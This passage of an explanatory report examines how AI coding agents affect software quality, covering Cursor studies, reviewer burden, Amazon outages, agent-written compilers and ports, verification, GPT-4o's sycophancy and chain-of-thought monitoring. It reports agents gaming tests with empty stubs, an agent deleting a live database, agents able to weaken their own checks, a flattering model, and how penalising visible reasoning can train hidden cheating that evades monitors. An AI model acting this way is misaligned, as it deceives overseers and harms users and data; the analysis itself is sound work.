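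The study could not measure how much anyone used Cursor. For example, one contributor might have added the instruction file and abandoned the tool a week later. The estimated harm to quality was larger in projects where the people who edited the instruction files also made at least 80% of the commits, which is some evidence that Cursor caused the harm.

No version of the method can rule out the effects of another change made at the same time. If a team decided to rebuild its product and adopted Cursor for the job, its code would probably have grown larger and more complex even without Cursor. Some comparison projects may also have used other AI tools that left no trace, so the results compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI.

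### Newer agents, and the structure of Java programs

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, three members of the team that studied Cursor, repeated the analysis for agents that open their own pull requests. They found that complexity rose by about 39% and warnings by about 18%. In the 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In the 117 that had already used one, commits and lines added did not clearly change, but complexity still rose by 43%. Complexity in this second group was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

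*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the same projects by whether their repositories contained instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them. The difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five even if the two groups responded equally. Teams that write instructions may also be more careful in general, and some wrote theirs only after adopting agents.

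A program's functions can become more complex without its overall structure eroding. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examined structural faults, such as dependency loops between packages, in 151 Java projects, 74 of which had adopted agentic tools. In the six months after adoption, the adopters' programs grew by 12.8% relative to similar projects, while structural faults rose by 1.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

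This is evidence against rapid erosion, though the published result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% in the number of faults to a rise of about 11%. At the upper end, faults would have grown almost as fast as the code. Nearly all the faults were dependency loops, so a change in a rarer type could go unnoticed. Faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines, so a manager who tracked that ratio would see an improvement even though nobody had removed any faults.

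Some agents' changes also seem to last. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a matched group of humans. Projects later reverted 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for humans. Agents' code was also less likely than human code to contain patterns that often signal a security problem, such as a password written into the program. However, reverts are an incomplete measure of harm because people revert only the changes they know to be bad, and a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time, as the one in Debian's patch did for twenty months.

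### Echoes of AI: a trial with human maintainers

SonarQube's scores only approximate how hard a program is to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty directly in *Echoes of AI* by asking people to extend code that others had written with or without AI. SWE-Maintain and CodeThread gave agents this task.

The experiment had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, each participant added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. Those who preferred AI tools used them, and the others worked without them. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant to one of the finished programs and asked them to extend it without AI help.

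In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, although participants had chosen their own way of working. Forty people then completed the second task starting from AI-assisted code, and 35 starting from code written without AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in completion time, perceived productivity, test coverage or final code quality. AI assistance therefore appeared to save time without making the next developer's job harder.

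The trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. With groups of 40 and 35, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation and would usually miss a difference half that size. The trial could easily have missed a penalty like the five percentage points in the agent benchmarks.

Only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If some gave up because the code was confusing, the results would leave out the worst cases, but similar numbers finished in each group, so there is no obvious sign of this. The quality score came from a tool sold by CodeScene, which employs the lead researcher, but the completion times do not depend on that score.

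The trial tested much lighter use of AI than the Cursor study. Participants used the assistants of late 2024, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. Each program went through one AI-assisted change before a human took over, whereas the Cursor projects accumulated changes for months. The trial could therefore have missed harm that builds up over many rounds of AI help. It is still better evidence than the Cursor study on whether AI-assisted code is inherently hard for people to work with, because it used random assignment and measured actual maintenance.

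### The burden on reviewers

A human reviewer is often the last local check before a change enters a program, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) studied this problem at a large multinational company. Developers there said that AI had led to more and larger pull requests, often of poor quality, and that submitters took too little responsibility for them. Some reviews became shallower. Developers who used AI to help review found it no easier to keep up than those who did not.

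GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used difference-in-differences to study open-source projects that adopted it. Pull requests from human contributors got through review faster, while those from bots took longer. But the number of pull requests rose sharply, so maintainers had more work overall. Later, people contributed less, while the increase from bots continued. The reviewer thus seems to have added to the total burden even though it sped up the review of human contributions. However, projects that expected many automated changes may have been keener to adopt it, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway.

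In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers said that low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers were at least a minor issue, and 25.9% called them a major problem. Some projects have responded by refusing code from outsiders. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers, and that GitHub now lets any project limit pull requests from outsiders or turn them off. These restrictions protect reviewers' time, but they also exclude people who might have become maintainers.

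The most dramatic figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring developers' work. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites Faros data on 22,000 developers, comparing each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. When AI use was highest, the median time in review was more than five times as long (a 441.5% increase). The number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3% higher, but their share of all merged pull requests fell if the total grew by more than that. There was no comparison group, and Faros has a commercial interest in showing that companies need monitoring.

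*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether AI-written pull requests are larger than human ones, how often projects accept them and how much effort they take to review. Many of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev, but include different agents and repositories. The evidence that reviewers face more work in total is therefore stronger than the evidence that a typical AI-written change is harder to review.

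### DORA's survey and the vendors' figures

DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations build and release software, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses from people in the industry for its 2025 report (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025). TechTarget (2025) reports that 90% of developers in the survey used AI, up from 76% a year earlier, and that more than 80% of respondents thought it had made them more productive.

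Organisations that used more AI also released software faster, which had not been the case the year before. But AI adoption still had "a negative relationship with software delivery stability" (Google Cloud, 2025). DORA measures stability partly by how often a release goes wrong and needs an urgent fix. Google attributes the instability to AI increasing the number of changes, which exposes weaknesses in later stages of delivery, such as testing. Teams with fast feedback and loosely coupled systems benefited, while those with slow processes and tightly coupled systems saw little or no gain.

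If a team makes twice as many changes and each is as safe as before, the number of failures doubles but the share of releases that fail stays the same. That share rises only if the changes become riskier or the checks become less effective. Overloaded reviewers could cause this, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish that they did. Teams might also turn to AI because they are already struggling. Google sells AI coding tools and has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks, so the result on stability is somewhat more credible than the one on speed.

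Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see speed improve before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster. If he is right, stability may catch up as companies improve their testing. The 2025 survey was done before much of the growth in agents' pull requests, so it is a poor guide to conditions in late 2026.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites other widely quoted figures from companies that sell products to address the problems they report. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 pull requests and reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code. Apiiro, a security firm, reported that developers who used AI introduced about ten times as many security issues. Apiiro's result seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that agents' code had fewer warning signs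 of security problems. The two are not strictly comparable, because a developer who writes much more code can introduce more issues in total even if each line is safer.

A survey by Fastly, which sells cloud services, found that nearly 30% of senior developers lost most of the time they had saved to fixing AI output, compared with 17% of junior developers. The junior developers may have had less to fix, or may have noticed fewer of the problems.

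In *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on AI and technical debt. They found that AI often worsens familiar kinds of debt, particularly in code, design and documentation. They also describe "fast-integration debt", which builds up when teams quickly accept generated code without proper oversight and then have to maintain it. But 73 of the sources were blogs, forum posts, industry reports and similar material, so the review is better evidence of what people worry about than of how often it happens. The review found no standard benchmark for measuring debt from AI-written code.

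*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study that would help fill this gap, but there are no results yet. The researchers plan to have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, then compare the two versions. Each agent would start from the developers' code rather than from earlier agents' fixes, so the study could measure the debt that each fix adds but might miss how one bad change makes the next one harder.

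### Amazon's outages and the argument over their cause

Amazon had several outages in late 2025 and early 2026. Some reports blamed AI coding tools, but the largest outage should not be attributed to them. It happened in October 2025, when a failure in DynamoDB, a database service, spread through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Hall (2026) explains in *AI code quality* that the published cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. The fault led an automatic system to erase the network address that other programs used to reach DynamoDB in the affected region. Amazon did not attribute the defect to AI-written code.

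A second AWS outage followed in December. The Financial Times reported that it happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon called the cause "user error".

In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of failures affecting its shopping website and app. Nolan reports that CNBC and the Financial Times had both seen internal documents for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

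Amazon said that the meeting was a regular weekly one and that only one of the incidents had involved AI. It said that an engineering team's error, unrelated to AI, had caused that incident, and that Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than they should have.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a person can mistakenly give an AI tool too much access and the tool can then make the damaging change. Nolan describes a smaller case in which the person responsible acknowledged both parts. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent treated the live system as safe to delete and destroyed a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the checks that should have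 prevented the deletion.

The outages at Amazon are publicly documented. Amazon says one of the incidents discussed in March involved AI, and its staff had at some point considered AI-assisted changes a factor in several. The deletion could have been an attempt to hide an embarrassing finding or a correction of a mistaken one. The public evidence does not show how many AI-assisted changes caused failures, whether human changes would have caused fewer, or whether AI gradually made Amazon's code worse. The company's own explanation suggests that the problem was a missing limit on how far one error could spread, which matters whether a person or an agent makes the error.

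Amazon has since revised its guidelines for engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced in October that the company would judge engineers by outcomes rather than by which tools they use. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) likewise describes guidelines that emphasise results for customers over how much engineers use AI. Engineers under pressure to use AI more have a reason to accept its changes quickly, so the new guidelines could encourage more careful review, unless managers measure outcomes mainly by how much code their teams release.

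## Codebases written almost entirely by agents, and the rules that hold them together

In most of the projects that adopted Cursor, agents worked alongside people. Since late 2025, a few teams have let agents write nearly all of a program, and some have described what went wrong and which rules helped. Most of these accounts come from AI companies writing about their own work, without a control group that did the same job under different rules, so they are better evidence of which problems arise than of how well the remedies work.

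### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C from scratch in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, several databases and the game Doom.

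No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the repository and started a new task as soon as it finished the last. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file. This prevented duplicate work, but agents on different tasks could still make conflicting changes.

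At first, each agent picked a different failing test and tried to make it pass. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the script moved some of the selected files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let different agents find different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

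Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke something that already worked. Carlini responded by running tests automatically on new commits and enforcing the results more strictly. Until then, agents could save time by running a random 1% or 10% of the tests. If a change breaks one test, an agent that runs 10% of them has a 90% chance of missing the failure. Each agent ran a different sample, so 16 samples of 10% would together have about an 81% chance of including that test (1 − 0.9^16), but another agent might find the failure only after more changes had built on the faulty one. Running every existing test before accepting a change avoids this delay.

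Carlini doesn't report how many regressions occurred before and after the stricter checks. He still wrote in his final assessment that new features and fixes "frequently broke existing functionality", and that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Tests can reject an agent's bad changes without making it able to write good ones.

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, examined the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and compared the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He thought the agents had made several design choices to pass the tests rather than to solve the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite. The tests that protected earlier behaviour apparently also narrowed what the agents tried to achieve.

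### OpenAI's million-line product

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that an OpenAI team began in an empty repository in August 2025. The team decided that people would write no code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the tools that checked it. After five months the repository held about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and later seven. They could review pull requests but did not have to.

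Codex copied patterns from the repository, including poor ones. Once an agent has written a function that guesses the format of incoming data, the next agent may treat guessing as the project's normal practice, and each new copy reinforces that impression. The team spent every Friday, 20% of its week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". If the mess grows in proportion to output and people clean at a constant speed, doubling the output would require two days of cleanup a week, and producing five times as much would leave no time for anything else.

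The engineers therefore wrote down "golden principles" in the repository. One is to prefer shared helper functions to new private ones, and another is never to guess the shape of data. Codex tasks now run regularly in the background to look for code that departs from these principles. They also update a quality grade for each part of the program and open small pull requests to fix the code. People can review most of these pull requests in under a minute.

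Frequent cleaning matters because bad patterns spread. If a single bad pattern doubled every working day, there would be two copies to remove after one day and 32 after five. Frequent cleaning differs from the prompts tested on SlopCodeBench, which made the agents' code cleaner at the start but mostly did not slow its decline.

Lopopolo reports that the approach has worked well so far, but gives no figures for faults or for the effort later changes require. He also says nobody on the team knows how the structure of such a program will hold up over years.

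The team's approach to tests was looser than Carlini's. Few checks could block a change, and when a test failed only intermittently, the team often ran it again instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo argues that with so much output, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is reasonable for faults that users notice at once, but a fault like the one in Debian's keys is hard to correct even when the edit itself is easy. Intermittent test failures can also be a sign of a race condition. If a fault makes a test fail in one run out of ten, a second run will pass 90% of the time.

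### A dependency rule and an edit it blocks

OpenAI's team divided each area of its product, such as the app's settings, into six layers: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Code may depend on other layers in one direction only. For example, the UI, which draws the screen, can use the business logic in the Service layer, but the Service layer can't use the UI.

Suppose the settings page uses a function in the UI layer, `formatDate`, to display dates in each user's preferred format. An agent has to add a weekly email, which the Service layer sends, and wants its dates to match. The shortest edit is to import `formatDate` from the UI. The email comes out right and the tests pass. But the two layers now depend on each other, so a later change to the screen could break the email.

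An automated rule can catch this without running the program. It reads the import statements in each file, works out each file's layer from its folder and compares the layers' positions. Service is fourth and UI is sixth, so Service may not import from UI, and the check rejects the edit. Lopopolo's team wrote its error messages to include repair instructions. Here the message could include an instruction to move `formatDate` to Config, the second layer, which both the email and the screen may use.

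The agent could also satisfy the rule by copying `formatDate` into the Service layer. This removes the forbidden import, but the program now has two versions of the function to keep consistent. OpenAI's principle about shared helpers covers this case, though duplicated logic is harder to detect automatically than an import.

A rule of this kind can also help repair an existing program. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz shows a 175-line script that agents used while porting the program Bun to Rust. The script gives each part a level from 0 upwards and lists the dependencies that point the wrong way. The agents had to remove circular dependencies between parts because Rust does not allow them between packages.

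### Large ports by newer models

Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, runs JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's founder, Sumner (2026), describes using up to 64 agents at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others only looked for faults in it. Before merging the new version, Sumner required it to pass Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million comparisons, with no test skipped or deleted.

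Users and developers still found 19 regressions. One had used up a safety margin. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and an agent had set the block size to a placeholder value of 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Another regression came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always evaluates the expression inside an `assert`, but Rust removes a `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds. The expression in this check also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so the feature worked in debug builds but failed in release builds.

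Some agents also took shortcuts when asked to make every part of the program compile, replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He reports that the shortcuts stopped within hours. Anthropic's guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* generalises this method. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the team adds a rule and has agents regenerate the affected code, rather than correcting each file by hand.

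Newer models have clearly made larger projects possible. In February 2026, porting 25,000 lines of the Ladybird browser took a developer two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). By September, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) described a port that came to 800,000 lines. But a port starts with a finished design, often one that people worked out over years. A successful port shows that agents can preserve a structure, but it is little evidence of whether they can keep their own designs in order as a program grows.

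A port also offers an unusually good check, because people can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. The Ladybird port had to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the original. Anthropic's guide describes a second port, of 165,000 lines, whose developer had no ready-made test suite that would work on both versions. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on each version, and agents fixed the differences.

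Comparing a new version of a system with the old one can protect behaviour that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live system often rely on quirks its tests don't cover. Claude wrote the core of the new version in about a week, but the company still had to check that it behaved like the old one. It compared the two versions, and teams of agents tracked down the differences. The method is less useful for new features, which have no old behaviour to match.

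### Limits that only tighten, and gradual release

A strict limit is hard to introduce in an old program because the code may already break it in hundreds of places. A team can instead record the current number of violations and reject any change that raises it. Suppose a program has 24 functions above a complexity limit. The team would reject a change that raised the count to 25, but if a change lowered it to 22, that would become the new maximum.

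Bun could use such a limit for the keyword `unsafe`, which marks places where Rust's compiler permits operations it can't check for memory errors. The ported code uses the keyword about 13,000 times. Sumner expects that number to fall, and a tightening limit would at least stop it from rising.

However, the number of violations can stay the same while the code gets worse, if an agent removes a mild violation and adds a serious one in the same change. The closest experimental evidence is the trial by Chapados and colleagues, in which most models met a complexity target mainly by splitting functions.

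Tests and limits work before a change goes live, and gradual release reduces the damage afterwards. A small share of users or servers gets the new version first, and the team returns everyone to the old one (a rollback) if errors increase. Sumner merged the Rust version of Bun on 14 May and offered it as a test version. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, began to use it on 17 June. The official release followed on 20 August (Bun, 2026), which left 14 weeks after the merge to find regressions while most users could stay on the Zig version.

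Prisma, an outside database company, tested the new version on problems it had already met. It reran a script that had made the old version use more and more memory, passing 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. The Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. A connection fault that used to appear after a pause was also gone. Prisma wanted the port to succeed because it was launching a product on it, but the memory test is at least a direct comparison on the same task.

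A small trial group will often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one session in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including a failure. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 300,000 sessions. Some faults, like those in Debian's patch and Microsoft's gateway fix, cause no visible errors during the trial.

### Proving the guarantee again after each change

Tests try only some of the inputs a program could receive. Bun's developers also use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. They have run Bun's parsers 100 billion times this way. But there are 2^64 possible eight-byte inputs, so even 100 billion different ones would cover about one in 184 million.

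A machine-checked proof can show that a guarantee holds across all the code it covers. Somebody first writes the guarantee as an exact statement, called a specification, such as "for every input, the program never writes outside its own memory". A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step. When the code changes, somebody has to update the proof and run the checker again. If a local change breaks the guarantee anywhere in that code, no valid proof exists, so the change can't pass.

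The best-known verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The proof took about 11 person-years, excluding work on general tools, and assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct.

The work needed to keep the proof up to date varied greatly from change to change. One new function that combined existing operations took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on, and the team needed about a person-year to prove the kernel correct again. That second change might have passed ordinary tests without anyone learning how much of the system it disturbed.

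AI has sharply reduced the labour of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so unlike the original seL4 proof, they don't assume that the compiler is correct. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, notes that verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

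OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Claude converted each library's existing fuzz tests into specifications, then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory.

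The checker verifies the 180 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. Upkeep could still be expensive, because even a harmless edit or a new compiler version can change the instructions and force somebody to redo part of the proof. AI can probably do most of this work, so the cost would shift from years of expert labour to computing time for each release.

People still have to read the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification services, but Debian's patch supports the point. Requiring a proof that OpenSSL never reads uninitialised memory would not have blocked the patch, which removed such reads. Only a separate specification requiring fresh randomness to affect the keys would have blocked it. Dependency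 rules and tests likewise protect only what somebody has stated or made into a test.

### Who can change the rules

An agent that can edit a rule can also weaken it. In the email example, the agent could make the check pass by adding one line to the rule's list of exceptions instead of removing the forbidden import. Codex wrote the dependency checks for OpenAI's product and often merges its own pull requests, so a weaker rule could take effect without anyone reading it. Lopopolo does not report that this has happened.

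The simplest protection is to let agents read the tests, rules and specifications but require a person to approve any change to them. Approving these changes need not take much time. OpenAI's team accepted about ten pull requests a day, and if 2% of them changed a rule, a person would have to review one such change every five days.

A team should also test its checks. Anthropic's guide recommends running a new test suite on the original program, where it should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where it should fail. It also calls for other agents to confirm that tests rewritten by agents are no weaker than before. For the dependency rule, the team could keep a sample file with a forbidden import and confirm that the rule still rejects it. That would reveal whether an agent had switched the rule off, but the team would have to review the rule itself to find an exception added only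 for `formatDate`.

Some protections in these projects were only instructions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes an instruction in the guide that Bun's agents followed not to use raw pointers (memory addresses that Rust does not check) just to silence the compiler. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running before he accepted the port, rather than relying on instructions alone.

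Requiring approval can also preserve a rule that has stopped making sense. For example, a rule that enforced the 5ESS's original design would have blocked support for mobile phones. When an agent asks for an exception, the reviewer has to know the design well enough to tell whether the rule is outdated or merely inconvenient. That may become harder for people who no longer write the code and seldom read it.

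## OpenAI's April 2025 model update: changes that tested well one by one

An automated rule can protect a program's structure by checking its import statements. But an AI model's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, none of them labelled "honesty" or "flattery". Developers therefore mostly find out what a change has done by giving the model prompts and judging its answers.

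In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update did well in testing, but within three days of starting the release, the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the changes combined

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such an update. The model first learns from examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts and several reward signals score them, based on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Staff often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it before launch.

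The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

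A new signal can weaken the effect of an existing one that nobody has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing signals score a frank answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and that three changes each add 0.12 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still scores 0.18 points higher with any one change, and 0.06 higher with any two. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.06 points higher. Training keeps moving the model towards whatever scores higher, so even this small difference could change its behaviour greatly over many rounds.

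The real changes were messier, because memory and newer data might not act through the reward. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised it as "relatively thin", and Willison (2025) compared the fuller version to a good report on a software outage. The two explanations, short-term feedback and a combination of changes, are compatible if the feedback signal caused most of the problem. Neither account gives results from retraining the model with each change left out in turn, which would show how much each contributed. The evidence that the update caused the problem is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it took a combination of changes.

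### Why good test results did not prevent the launch

OpenAI tested the combined model, whereas Microsoft had not tested its gateway fix under the conditions that later coincided. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the model. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.

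OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in such a test whether or not its answers have improved. A test with more users would have had the same problem.

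OpenAI trusted good metrics over a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' warning looks more important in hindsight than it did then. We can't judge how much weight it deserved without knowing how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI does not report.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. To reduce the harm quickly, staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

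OpenAI then said it would treat problems in areas such as deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress rather than to block releases. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned optional early trials for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

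### Claude's lower-quality answers in 2025 and 2026

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that run it. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and up to 16% after a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers.

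Engineers had added a workaround for a fault that occasionally made Claude miss the most likely next word. In August they rewrote the related code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault in the compiler for Google's chips.

Claude ran on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on each. Users' complaints therefore did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

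Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in its coding tool and related products.

| Change | In effect | Result of local checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less capable on tests, much faster | Users found Claude less intelligent and preferred the old default |
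| Delete old reasoning once when a user returns after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by staff | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful |
| Limit final answers to 100 words and text between actions to 25 | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing | A broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation |

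InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping, but only the first two in the table were ever in effect at the same time. Each could do harm alone, and their main joint effect was to make the complaints harder to interpret, because different users had different problems at different times.

The deletion bug was an ordinary programming mistake, but an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one known bug, so it does not show how many others Opus 4.7 would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

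A small drop in quality is also hard to tell apart from chance variation. Suppose a model passes about 70% of 500 test tasks. The difference between two versions then has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a real drop of three points would often look like noise. To detect that drop four times out of five, a developer would need roughly 3,700 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same ones.

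Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to test the effect of removing each line. It will gradually release changes that might make Claude less capable, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

### When training rewards could see a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that checking this text can catch far more misbehaviour than checking only actions and answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call this checking an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. But researchers worry that changes in training could make the text less revealing.

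Suppose a coding model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions cheating. On a task that it can't solve honestly, an honest attempt earns 0, cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training would favour silent cheating. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 1, so the model would have no incentive to hide its cheating and a monitor would have a better chance of noticing it.

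Anthropic says it does not train against the chain of thought. But in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, which are single attempts at a training task. The error affected only tasks involving operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

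Anthropic found more leaks later. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August estimates of the share of episodes that had exposed reasoning and went into training:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
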